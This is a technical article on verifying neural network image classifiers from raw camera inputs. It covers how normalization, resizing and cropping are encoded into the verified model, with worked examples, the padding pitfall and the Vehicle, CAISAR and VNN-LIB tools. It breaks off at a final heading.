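# Verifying Neural Networks from Raw Inputs: Encoding Preprocessing and Image Transformations in the Verified Model

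## What a verifier proves, and where preprocessing enters

Neural network verification proves mathematically how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Testing can show that a fault exists, but it checks one input at a time, while a proof covers every input in the set. For image classifiers, researchers usually prove properties narrower than general correctness, as Albarghouthi (2021) describes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat. The most studied of these properties is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the network's answer.

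A verifier treats the network as a graph of operations on real numbers and analyzes it one operation at a time. In a deployed system, software resizes, crops and rescales the camera's pixels before they reach the network. A proof about the network alone does not cover this preprocessing. Researchers have found several ways to include it in the verified model, and how well they work depends on the arithmetic involved.

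### From camera pixels to the network input

The raw input is the data as the system receives it, here an array of 8-bit pixel values (whole numbers from 0 to 255). The network input is the array of numbers that enters the first trained layer. The preprocessing map p is the function that turns the raw input into the network input.

The documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50*, a widely used image classifier, describes its preprocessing map. The code resizes the image to 256 pixels, crops the central 224 by 224 square, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and then standardizes each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for red). A second set of trained weights for the same architecture requires a resize to 232 pixels instead, so the preprocessing map is as much a part of the model as the weights are.

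A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 numbers across its three colour channels. Resizing the shorter side to 256 gives an image of about 341 by 256, and the crop leaves 150,528 numbers. If one of them is a red value of 128, dividing it by 255 gives 0.502, and standardizing gives (0.502 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 0.074. One step on the camera's scale, from 128 to 129, raises the network input by about 0.017.

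Resizing needs pixel values at positions that fall between the original pixels. Bilinear interpolation computes such a value as a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the position lies a fraction a of the way from column i to column i+1, and a fraction b of the way from row j to row j+1, the new value is

V = (1−a)(1−b)·I(i, j) + a(1−b)·I(i+1, j) + (1−a)b·I(i, j+1) + ab·I(i+1, j+1)

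where I(i, j) is the pixel in column i and row j. Let a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, and let the four pixels be 100 and 140 in the upper row and 60 and 200 in the lower. The weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, so V = 37.5 + 17.5 + 22.5 + 25 = 102.5.

Resizing an image to a known size fixes a and b in advance, so the weights are constants and V is a linear function of the pixels. Libraries that smooth an image while shrinking it average over more than four pixels, but still with constant weights. Rotation by an unknown angle is harder because a and b depend on the angle, and the formula multiplies one unknown by another.

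### Specifications, soundness and completeness

A verifier tries to prove a specification, which states that for every input in a given set, the output satisfies a given condition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the general form as "if x lies in D_in, then f(x) lies in D_out", where f is the network. Albarghouthi calls the two halves the precondition and the postcondition. An input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition is a counterexample. The most common input set is a box, which sets a lower and upper limit for each coordinate. For robustness around an image c, the box contains every x whose coordinates each differ from those of c by at most ε.

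Two standards let different tools work on the same problem. ONNX is a file format that stores a network as a graph of operations. VNN-LIB is a language for writing the specification as inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property it accepts. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property is true. Researchers consider unsoundness much worse than incompleteness. In the annual competition for these tools, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One benchmark consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

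Complete verification is NP-complete for common networks and properties, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that verification becomes difficult in practice beyond a few million neurons. Soundness is also limited, because most verifiers analyze networks in real arithmetic, while computers run them in rounded floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats verifying the theoretical model and verifying the deployed network as different problems.

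Researchers usually report results on image classifiers as certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves it will still classify correctly under every change in the specified set. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, the verifier proves 70 of those robust, an attack finds counterexamples for 12, and 8 remain undecided. The certified accuracy is 70%, and the true robust accuracy on these images is between 70% and 78%.

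### Bounds through one neuron

A small example shows how a verifier derives a statement about the output from a set of inputs. The input x ranges over [0, 1]. The network computes z = 4x − 1, applies the common activation function ReLU to get h = max(0, z), and outputs y = h − 2x. The specification requires y ≥ −0.75 for every x in the range. This holds because y ranges over [−0.5, 1].

Interval bound propagation carries only a lower and an upper limit through each operation. For x in [0, 1], z lies in [−1, 3] and h in [0, 3]. The term −2x lies in [−2, 0], because a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval. Adding the intervals for h and −2x gives y in [−2, 3]. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification. The method does not track that h and −2x depend on the same x, so it allows h to be smallest when x is largest.

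A linear relaxation keeps that connection. It encloses the nonlinear function between two linear functions over the given range. When z runs from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, the tightest upper line for ReLU joins its two endpoints:

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The lower line is h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is h ≤ 0.75(z + 1). Substituting z = 4x − 1 gives h ≤ 3x, so y ≤ 3x − 2x = x, which is at most 1.

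The lower bound depends on α:

- With α = 0, y ≥ −2x, which is at least −2.
- With α = 1, y ≥ 2x − 1, which is at least −1.
- With α = 0.5, y ≥ (2x − 0.5) − 2x = −0.5, and this proves the specification.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, explain how two well-known methods choose α. DeepPoly uses 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. Here that is 1, so DeepPoly would return "unknown". α-CROWN searches for a good α by gradient descent, which takes longer.

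These methods look more precise on a single neuron than they are on a whole network, because the errors of many neurons add up. Even on the small example network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval propagation gives an output range of [−56, 32], while the true range is [−33.0, 18.89].

Complete verifiers remove the looseness by treating the two halves of ReLU as separate cases. Mixed-integer programming adds a binary variable that selects the case (h = 0 when it is 0, h = z when it is 1), and an optimization solver then finds the exact minimum of y. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers treat each ReLU as a logical either/or and search for a consistent set of choices that would violate the specification. If none exists, the property holds. Many current tools instead use branch and bound, which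 Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe as alternating between computing bounds and splitting the problem into smaller ones. A network with n ReLU neurons can have 2ⁿ cases, and good bounds matter because they rule out most of them early.

The bounding methods all need an abstract transformer for each operation in the graph. This is a rule that turns a sound description of the operation's inputs into a sound description of its outputs. The interval rule for ReLU and the pair of lines are both examples. A proof can cover a preprocessing step if someone can supply such a rule for it, and the proof will be useful if the rule is tight.

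### Network inputs, raw inputs and transformation parameters

Three different statements can all go by the name of robustness, even when they concern the same photograph c.

1. A property on network inputs: the answer stays the same for every tensor within ε of p(c).
2. A property on raw inputs: the answer stays the same for every image whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most k steps on the scale from 0 to 255.
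3. A property on transformation parameters: the answer stays the same for every image that results from changing c by, say, a rotation of up to 5 degrees. A transformation parameter is the number that controls the change, such as the angle.

Proving a property for network inputs does not necessarily prove the corresponding property for raw inputs. Let c be an image that is already 224 by 224, so that p only rescales and standardizes. Suppose the network classifies the image as "stop sign" as long as the standardized red value of one particular pixel stays below 0.105, and the camera recorded 128 there, which p turns into 0.074. A verifier can prove that the label stays the same under every change of up to ε = 0.03 in the network input, since 0.074 + 0.03 is 0.104. But a camera value of 130 becomes 0.108, so two steps of camera noise change the label even though the proof is correct. Someone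 who took 0.03 to refer to the scale from 0 to 1 would expect the proof to cover seven steps, but it covers only one.

The repair is easy here because standardization turns a box of pixels into another box, whose sides are simple to compute. Resizing is harder because one camera pixel can affect several network inputs, which then vary together, and a box cannot express that dependence. The smallest box around all the resized images therefore also contains tensors that no photograph would produce. A proof over that larger box still holds for the raw images, but a failed proof is inconclusive because the counterexample may be one of those impossible tensors.

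Pixel boxes match the images produced by a transformation even less closely. To formalize the property that a slightly brighter or darker image should keep its label, Albarghouthi's textbook lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 28 by 28 handwritten digit, this box lets 784 pixels vary independently, although a brightness change has only one parameter. The box contains every uniform shift of up to 0.1, but also images where one pixel brightens and its neighbour darkens. Rotated images can lie far outside the box, because turning the digit by a few degrees can move a white stroke onto a black pixel, changing that pixel by nearly 1. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) writes the changed image as τ(x, δ), where δ is the transformation parameter, and calls it a central challenge to choose an input set that stays as close as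 possible to the images τ can produce.

Le and colleagues measured how much this choice can matter by verifying a network that reconstructs images from a wireless signal. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates every received symbol by the same angle, but a box gives each symbol its own independent interval. The researchers instead placed the rotation in front of the network as a linear layer with two numbers as its input. For angle errors of up to 10 degrees, they certified 192 cases with this encoding and 19 with the box, using the same robust training for both.

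### Connecting the proof to the raw input

The most direct way to include preprocessing is as an exact layer. If p consists of operations that a verifier already handles, an engineer can place it in front of the network and verify the combined model f(p(x)). Cropping selects pixels, resizing takes weighted averages, and standardization is one multiplication and one addition per value, so all three can be encoded this way, at least in real arithmetic. The specification can then use the units of the raw data. In *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, the network expects normalized inputs, but the specification ranges over realistic patient values and applies to normalization and network together. This partly closes the embedding gap, the distance between a property as an expert states it and the property the verifier checks. However, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point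 out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, merging models for verification means that the verified file is no longer the file that runs in deployment.

If a step has no exact encoding that the verifier accepts, a sound over-approximation can replace it. This is a set that contains every network input the step could produce, and possibly some others. Rotation needs this treatment because it involves sines, cosines and products of unknowns. Some tools can already bound such functions inside a graph. Kaulen and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose proposers built trigonometric formulas into the network file because the specification language could not express them.

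A statistical certificate for a smoothed classifier does not use the graph. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many randomly changed copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer, and a theorem then bounds how far the input can move before that answer changes. Because the method uses sampling, the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, and it applies to the smoothed classifier rather than to the original network. But smoothing works at a larger scale. In the comparison in *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), complete verifiers reached networks for the small images of CIFAR-10, while smoothing reached ImageNet, whose photographs are about the size of the example photograph used here. Verifiers that work on the graph have since begun to attempt that size. The 2025 competition included an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, with properties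 that allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel value to all 150,528.

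## Normalization, resizing and cropping as exact first layers

The easiest preprocessing to verify is affine, meaning it has the form p(x) = Ax + c, where A is a constant matrix and c is a constant vector. Standardizing, resizing to a fixed size and cropping all have this form, as do dense and convolutional layers.

Many verifiers handle affine operations without loss of precision. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe how this works for zonotopes, one of the tool's set representations. Each coordinate of a zonotope is a centre value plus a weighted sum of noise symbols. Each symbol ranges over [−1, 1] and can appear in several coordinates. An affine layer changes only the centres and weights, so the new zonotope contains exactly the outputs the layer can produce. For ReLU, PyRAT has to over-approximate. The SMT-based verifier in *Marabou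 2.0* (2024) stores affine operations as linear equations, which is also exact.

A sequence of affine steps is also affine. If the code resizes, crops and then standardizes an image, multiplying out the matrices gives a single A and c for the whole preprocessing map.

### Folding normalization into the first layer

Let W and b be the weights and biases of the first dense layer, and let μ and σ hold the mean and standard deviation for each input value. Write diag(1/σ) for the matrix with the values 1/σ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standardization and the dense layer together compute

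W·diag(1/σ)·(x − μ) + b = W·diag(1/σ)·x + (b − W·diag(1/σ)·μ)

The right-hand side is again a dense layer, with new weights and biases:

W' = W·diag(1/σ)

b' = b − W·diag(1/σ)·μ

Suppose a neuron gives the standardized red value of one pixel a weight of 0.458 and has a bias of 0.1. With μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229, folding standardization into the neuron changes the weight to 0.458 / 0.229 = 2 and the bias to 0.1 − 2 × 0.485 = −0.87. For the camera value 128 (0.502 after rescaling, 0.074 after standardization), the original neuron computes 0.458 × 0.074 + 0.1 = 0.134, and the folded neuron computes 2 × 0.502 − 0.87 = 0.134. Dividing the new weight by 255 as well lets the network take camera values directly.

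Verification tools already use this algebra inside the network. *DNNV*, by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, presents a framework that rewrites networks so that they work with more verifiers. One of its rewrites removes batch normalization, a layer that subtracts a mean m, divides by the square root of a variance v, multiplies by γ and adds β. If a convolution comes just before it, DNNV multiplies the convolution's weights by γ/√v and replaces its bias b with (γ/√v)(b − m) + β. If no suitable layer comes before it, DNNV turns the batch normalization into a separate convolution.

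Standardization at the front of a network has the same form as batch normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0, but no layer precedes it. It is equivalent to a convolution with a 1 by 1 kernel that multiplies each channel by 1/σ and adds −μ/σ, at each pixel separately. This is often the safest encoding because it leaves the trained weights unchanged.

Some software builds normalization into the network. In MATLAB, the input layer can standardize or rescale the data. MathWorks' reference page *verifyNetworkRobustness* lists four such settings that MATLAB's robustness check has accepted since 2023, including subtracting the mean and full standardization. The check does not accept custom normalization functions. When the input layer normalizes the data, the user gives the lower and upper input limits in the units of the data before normalization.

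All of this is exact in real arithmetic, but a computer rounds W', so the folded network's output can differ from the deployed network's in the last digits. MathWorks warns that rounding errors can, in rare cases, push the network's output outside the computed bounds. PyRAT has a mode that rounds every operation in the pessimistic direction to keep its bounds valid for real arithmetic, but that mode runs only on the CPU.

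### How normalization changes a radius

Suppose the specification allows every pixel value to change by two camera steps, so that ε = 2/255, or about 0.00784, on the scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviations for red, green and blue in the ResNet-50 example are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Dividing by them gives these radii in the network input:

| Channel | σ | Radius in the network input |
|---|---|---|
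| Red | 0.229 | 0.0342 |
| Green | 0.224 | 0.0350 |
| Blue | 0.225 | 0.0349 |

No single radius matches all three channels. The largest, 0.0350, is sound because it covers two steps in every channel, but it requires proving slightly more than necessary. The smallest, 0.0342, corresponds to 1.96 camera steps in the green channel, and since pixels take whole values, the proof covers only one step there. Using 0.00784 without the conversion would cover less than half a step in each channel, and therefore no camera image other than the original.

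An engineer can avoid the problem by folding the normalization into the network and stating ε in pixel units, or by converting the specification. Shriver and colleagues show the conversion for Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale clothing images with mean 0.2860 and standard deviation 0.3530. Their example specification divides ε by the standard deviation and restricts each network input to between −mean/std and (1 − mean)/std, or about −0.81 to 2.02, because no real pixel falls outside that range. Without this restriction, the verifier would have to prove the property for pixels darker than black, and might report one of them as a counterexample.

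The shape of the input set can change too. An ℓ2 ball of radius r around an image c contains every image x for which the squared differences from c add up to at most r². Let z be the standardized version of x. Since each xᵢ − cᵢ equals σᵢ(zᵢ − p(c)ᵢ), the condition becomes

Σ σᵢ²(zᵢ − p(c)ᵢ)² ≤ r²

This describes an ellipsoid whose half-width in coordinate i is r/σᵢ. For r = 0.5, the half-widths are 2.18 for red, 2.23 for green and 2.22 for blue. A verifier that accepts only balls can use the ball of radius 2.23, which contains the ellipsoid. With normalization inside the network, the input set stays a ball. Randomized smoothing must also add its random noise before the image is standardized if the certified ℓ2 radius is to refer to pixels.

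### The border error in padded convolutions

Folding needs more care when the first layer is a convolution. A convolution applies a small kernel of weights at many positions, and at the edge of the image, part of the kernel falls outside it. Zero padding surrounds the image with zeros so that the layer can compute an output at the edge.

In the original system, these zeros surround the standardized image. A standardized value of 0 corresponds to a raw value of μ, so the padding acts as a border in the average colour. After folding, the zeros surround the raw image, where 0 is black. In the red channel, black corresponds to a standardized value of −0.485 / 0.229, or about −2.12. The folded network therefore computes different outputs along the edge.

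For example, suppose a single row of pixels is standardized with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, and its first two raw pixels are 0.75 and 0.5, which become 1 and 0. The kernel has three weights, all equal to 1, and the bias is 0.

- The original layer pads with 0, so its first output is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.
- Folding gives three weights of 4 and a bias of −6. With zero padding on the raw row, the first output is 4 × (0 + 0.75 + 0.5) − 6 = −1.
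- With μ as the padding value, the first output is 4 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5) − 6 = 1, which is correct.

ResNet-50 starts with a 7 by 7 convolution that adds three pixels of padding on each side and moves two pixels at a time. Of its 112 by 112 output positions, 663 (about 5%) depend on some padding. Later layers spread the error inwards.

The correct fold pads each channel of the raw image with that channel's μ and then applies the convolution without further padding. Some tools don't allow this padding inside the layer; MathWorks' check, for example, accepts only a padding value of 0 for some layers. An alternative is to subtract μ in a separate layer and fold only the division by σ into the kernel. Zero padding is then correct, because 0 divided by σ is still 0.

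This mistake can easily go unnoticed. When a verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV runs it through the network to confirm that it violates the property. Such a check can expose a bad conversion if it uses the original network, but a proof provides no counterexample to check. Comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks on a few ordinary images, including some with bright edges, can reveal the mistake before verification.

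### Resizing, cropping and grayscale conversion as matrices

If x is the vector of an image's pixels, the resized image is Rx, where each row of the matrix R contains the averaging weights for one output pixel and zeros everywhere else.

ONNX's *Resize*, the reference page for that format's resizing operator, includes an example small enough to write out. The input has two rows of four pixels, with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8. The operator shrinks both sides by a factor of 0.6 and rounds the new dimensions down, which leaves one row of two pixels. By default, it places output pixel i at position (i + 0.5) / 0.6 − 0.5 in the original. The two output pixels therefore lie at columns 0.33 and 2, and both lie at row 0.33. Bilinear interpolation gives these weights:

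| | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The outputs are 2.67 and 4.33, which match the values on the reference page. Pixels 4 and 8 do not affect the outputs. Plain bilinear interpolation skips pixels when it shrinks an image by a lot, so a verifier can correctly prove that the label does not depend on the skipped pixels. With antialiasing, which is off by default in ONNX, the filter widens as the image shrinks, and more pixels contribute to each output.

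The other steps are simpler:

- Cropping keeps some rows of the identity matrix and drops the rest.
- Padding adds rows of zeros to the matrix and puts the fill value in the constant vector c.
- Grayscale conversion has three weights per row, commonly 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue.
- Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel per output, so each row contains a single 1.

Cubic interpolation is also linear, but some of its weights are negative, so the result can leave the range of the original pixels. In one of ONNX's examples, enlarging an image with values from 1 to 16 produces values from 0.47 to 16.53. Negative weights also amplify noise. With ONNX's default coefficient, a point halfway between pixels in both directions can change by up to 1.89ε when every raw pixel changes by at most ε. Image software that stores 8-bit values has to clip results to the range 0 to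 255. This step is not affine, but two ReLUs express it exactly: clip(y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 255). ReLUs cannot exactly express the rounding to whole numbers that follows.

The matrix must describe the resizing that the deployed software performs, because conventions differ and a proof that uses the wrong one applies to a different system. If the operator aligns the corner pixels of the old and new images instead of using its default positions, the example above gives 1 and 4 rather than 2.67 and 4.33. For cubic interpolation, ONNX lists a coefficient of −0.75 for PyTorch and −0.5 for some cases in TensorFlow.

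### Keeping the connection between neighbouring pixels

Three raw pixels are enough to show what a box around the resized image loses. Call them a, b and c, let each lie between 0 and 1, and let the resize produce two outputs:

u = (a + b)/2 and v = (b + c)/2

Each output can take any value from 0 to 1, so the smallest box containing every possible resized image is the full unit square. But both outputs depend on b, and their difference, u − v = (a − c)/2, always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The pairs (u, v) that can occur therefore form a hexagon that covers three quarters of the square.

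Suppose the specification requires u − v ≤ 0.6, which is true for every raw image. A verifier that starts from the box finds the counterexample u = 1, v = 0, even though b would have to be both 1 and 0 to produce it. The verifier can prove the property if it starts from a, b and c instead. In zonotope form, the outputs are u = 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ and v = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the noise symbols for the three raw pixels. The shared symbol e₂ cancels in the subtraction, so the range of u − v is exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

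Interval propagation loses this connection even when the resize is in the graph, and returns [−1, 1] for the difference. Multiplying the matrices first fixes this case. The combined layer has weights 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for a, b and c, and interval propagation then gives the exact range.

The benefit of including the resize depends on how much the averages overlap. When bilinear resizing without antialiasing shrinks an image to less than half its size in each direction, no two outputs share a raw pixel. If the raw pixels vary independently, so do the resized ones, and the box on the resized image is exact. Including the resize then adds computation without improving precision. Antialiasing makes the averages overlap again, and enlarging an image creates the strongest dependence. For example, doubling both sides of a 2 by 2 image gives 16 outputs that depend on only four numbers.

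### The cost of starting from a full-size image

A 1920 by 1080 pixel colour frame has 6,220,800 raw values. The 224 by 224 pixel network input has 150,528, so starting from the raw frame makes the verifier's input about 41 times larger.

The resize matrix does not have to be stored in full. The full matrix would have 150,528 rows and 6,220,800 columns, or about 940 billion entries, and would take up 3.7 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Almost all of these entries are zero. Bilinear and cubic resizing also work on rows and columns separately, so the code can compute AXBᵀ for each colour channel X, where A combines the pixel rows and B combines the pixel columns. With the crop included, A is 224 by 1080 and B is 224 by 1920 for this frame, a total of 672,000 entries.

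Tracking how each later value depends on each raw pixel is the larger burden. A zonotope with a separate noise symbol for every raw value needs up to 6,220,800 weights per coordinate. Many of these weights start at zero, but layers that mix many pixels gradually make them nonzero. The backward methods in auto_LiRPA, the library used by the competition-winning verifier α,β-CROWN, work from the output towards the input. Bounding one class score takes one coefficient per raw value, or about 25 megabytes. But these methods also need bounds for the intermediate neurons, and a large network has many thousands of those.

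Removing pixels that cannot affect the network's output shrinks the input without weakening the proof. ResNet-50's resize and crop use a central square of about 945 by 945 pixels from the original frame, which leaves 2.7 million raw values. Without antialiasing, each resized value depends on at most four raw values, so at most about 600,000 remain.

Affine preprocessing adds no ReLUs, so the worst-case number of ReLU cases stays the same, but splitting the ranges of several million pixels is infeasible. This favours tools that split the problem by neuron over tools that split it by input. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

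### Which tools accept a resize operator

A fixed resize is mathematically simple, but a verifier still has to recognize the operator in the network file. Verifiers that read ONNX files often support different parts of the format. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues counted 22 supported ONNX operations for ERAN, 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet. Those counts are out of date, but the current documentation is still uneven.

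- **NNV.** The layer list in NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* includes a two-dimensional resizing layer, which it describes as interpolation, and a separate upsampling layer. The feature overview by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, names convolution, pooling and several other layer types but not resizing.
- **nnenum.** Its developers' description in the 2025 competition report covers all linear layers that the ONNX runtime supports. A resize with constant dimensions is linear in all three interpolation modes, so it should qualify.
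- **α,β-CROWN.** The documentation of auto_LiRPA promises bounds for general computation graphs in PyTorch. The user writes the forward computation, and the library derives the bounds. This is a broad claim about graphs, and it does not settle which resize modes work.
- **pyNeVer.** The documentation of pyNeVer limits verification to fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, so a user has to rewrite the resize first.

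None of these descriptions guarantees a particular combination of interpolation mode, pixel positions and antialiasing, so anyone who needs the operator has to test the exact file.

Rewriting the resize usually avoids the question. If the image shrinks by a whole-number factor, the weights are the same at every position, so a convolution can compute the resize. For example, halving both sides with ONNX's default positions averages each 2 by 2 block, which is a stride-2 convolution with four weights of 0.25. Shrinking 1080 rows to 256 has a factor of about 4.22, so the weights change from one output pixel to the next and repeat only every 32 output pixels. Multiplying by constant matrices handles this case directly. The full matrix R also works for a tool that accepts only dense layers, but only for small images. In Marabou, each resized pixel becomes one linear equation.

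DNNV's results suggest that such rewriting is worthwhile. By simplifying networks and translating properties and file formats, DNNV raised verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. Rewriting the resize solves the operator support problem but leaves the input as large as before.

### When the weights stop being constant

The matrix R depends on the size of the original image. PyTorch's preprocessing for ResNet-50 resizes the shorter side to 256, so a 640 by 480 photograph shrinks by a factor of 1.9 and a 1920 by 1080 frame by 4.2. ONNX has an option that does the same, computing the scale from the input's dimensions to preserve the image's proportions.

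A camera with a fixed resolution needs only one matrix, but a web service that accepts uploads needs one for every image size, and a proof for one size does not carry over to another. A service that allows any size up to 4000 by 3000 pixels has 12 million possible sizes. The simplest remedy is to restrict the system to a few sizes and verify each one.

Crops that depend on the image are harder to encode. Many systems run a detector to find, say, a traffic sign, then crop that region and resize it for a classifier. ONNX's resize operator can take the crop coordinates as an input. If the coordinates can vary, the interpolation weights vary with them, and products of unknowns appear, as they do in a rotation. The same happens with a blur whose kernel can change. Standardizing each image by its own mean and standard deviation is not affine either, because the divisor depends on the pixels.

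## Stating properties in raw units, and what the composed graph assumes

An aircraft engineer states a safety property in feet and feet per second, but the verifier usually receives inequalities over normalized numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, who introduced the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch, describe the underlying problem in *Vehicle* (2024) as the lack of a practical method for proving that the property in network units implies the one in real-world units.

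Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, name normalization and image resizing as typical causes of the gap. Discrete inputs also cause it. If a system encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, users often give the verifier the whole interval from 0 to 1, because handling the cases separately takes a lot of computation. The verifier may then return a counterexample with a value such as 0.97, which means nothing in the application.

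### One collision-avoidance property in two sets of units

ACAS Xu is a set of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network takes five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It computes a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a left turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

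Property φ1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. In that situation, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1500. The networks work with normalized numbers, so someone has to subtract a mean from each limit and divide by a range. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* lists the constants, which give these limits:

| Quantity | Limit in raw units | Mean | Range | Normalized limit |
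|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | ≥ 55,947.691 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | ≥ 0.6 |
| Own speed | ≥ 1145 | 650 | 1100 | ≥ 0.45 |
| Intruder speed | ≤ 60 | 600 | 1200 | ≤ −0.45 |
| Clear-of-conflict score | < 1500 | 7.5189 | 373.9499 | < 3.991 |

An aviation expert can judge whether 1500 is the right threshold for the score, but the normalized value, 3.991, is hard to check without the normalization constants. Mistakes in the conversion are also hard to notice. If someone leaves 1500 unconverted in the normalized file, the verifier checks whether the raw score stays below about 560,932, and it would probably find a correct but useless proof quickly.

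### Vehicle rewrites the property

Vehicle is a specification language in which the user writes down both the property and the preprocessing. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car that has to stay on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A small network takes the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in velocity. The researchers used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to show that the car never leaves the road if the wind and the sensor error stay within set limits and the network satisfies

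−1.25 < y + 2s − r < 1.25

whenever s and r lie between −3.25 and 3.25. Here s is the current reading, r is the previous reading (both in metres from the centre of the road), and y is the network's output.

The network takes the normalized readings a = (s + 4)/8 and b = (r + 4)/8. Vehicle solves these equations for s and r and substitutes the results into the property. Since 2s − r equals 16a − 8b − 4, the property fails exactly when a and b lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and either y + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25 or y + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75. Vehicle sends these two cases to Marabou as separate queries. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

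This method leaves the network file unchanged, and for normalization it adds almost no work. Resizing is harder because there are more raw pixels than network inputs, so solving for the raw pixels leaves some of them as variables. Vehicle can remove these variables by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which pairs every lower limit on a variable with every upper limit. In the three-pixel example from the previous section, where u = (a + b)/2 and v = (b + c)/2, the shared pixel b has three lower limits (0, 2u − 1 and 2v − 1) and three upper limits (1, 2u and 2v). The nine pairs reduce to six useful inequalities, which exactly describe the hexagon of possible outputs. With thousands of overlapping pixels, however, the number of inequalities can become unmanageable.

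Vehicle also accepts only properties that Marabou can handle, namely linear constraints. If a specification multiplies two unknowns, Vehicle reports an error and shows where the problem arose. Daggitt and colleagues say their method does not yet suit computer vision well, because it needs a clear definition of correct behaviour.

### CAISAR rewrites the network

CAISAR, a verification platform from the French research institute CEA List, moves the conversion into the network file. As Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, explain, the user writes the normalization as ordinary functions in the specification. CAISAR searches the formula for arithmetic that the verifier's input language cannot express and turns it into ONNX operators. For φ1, the new graph works roughly as follows:

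1. *Gather* nodes pick out the five raw measurements one at a time.
2. *Sub* and *Div* nodes subtract the mean and divide by the range.
3. A *Concat* node joins the five results into one vector, which enters the original network.
4. *Mul* and *Add* nodes convert the clear-of-conflict score back to its original scale.

The property file can then contain 55,947.691 and 1500 directly. The same technique can connect several networks, and CAISAR can send the result to nine existing tools without modifying them. CAISAR translates only simple arithmetic, because few verifiers support operators such as conditionals. It also handles each number separately, although most verifiers work fastest on large arrays.

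Daggitt and colleagues wrote that CAISAR does not close the embedding gap, while Alberti and colleagues present its graph rewriting as a way to bridge that gap. The ACAS Xu example supports Alberti and colleagues' claim for normalization. But Vehicle can also export the verified property to a proof about the whole system, as in the car example. CAISAR's advantage is that it works with many verifiers, while Vehicle sends its queries only to Marabou.

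### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Both tools produce queries for the verifier in a simpler language, and VNN-LIB is the standard one. Roy and colleagues gave version 2.0 a precise grammar, which has no construct for preprocessing. An input declaration consists of a name, a number type and a shape, with no place for a unit or normalization constants. Users cannot define functions. They can only add, subtract, multiply and compare constants and the values of declared networks, and join comparisons with "and" and "or".

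The grammar still allows three ways to state a property in raw units:

- **Arithmetic in the property.** If X is the normalized distance, the user can write 60,261·X + 19,791.091 ≥ 55,947.691. This works for normalization but quickly becomes impractical for resizing.
- **Preprocessing as a second network.** Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, so the user can declare the preprocessing map as its own network and require its outputs to equal the classifier's inputs. The two files stay separate, as they may be in deployment. But the language compares single numbers only, so ResNet-50 would need 150,528 equations.
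- **Preprocessing inside the network file.** The declared input is then the raw input. The query can also refer to the normalized values as a hidden layer, which allows a property to restrict both.

The language has no sines, cosines or interpolation, so anything beyond polynomial arithmetic has to go into a network file. Verifiers don't have to support every feature, and a tool can report, for example, that it accepts only single-network queries.

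### Ten properties in raw units on four verifiers

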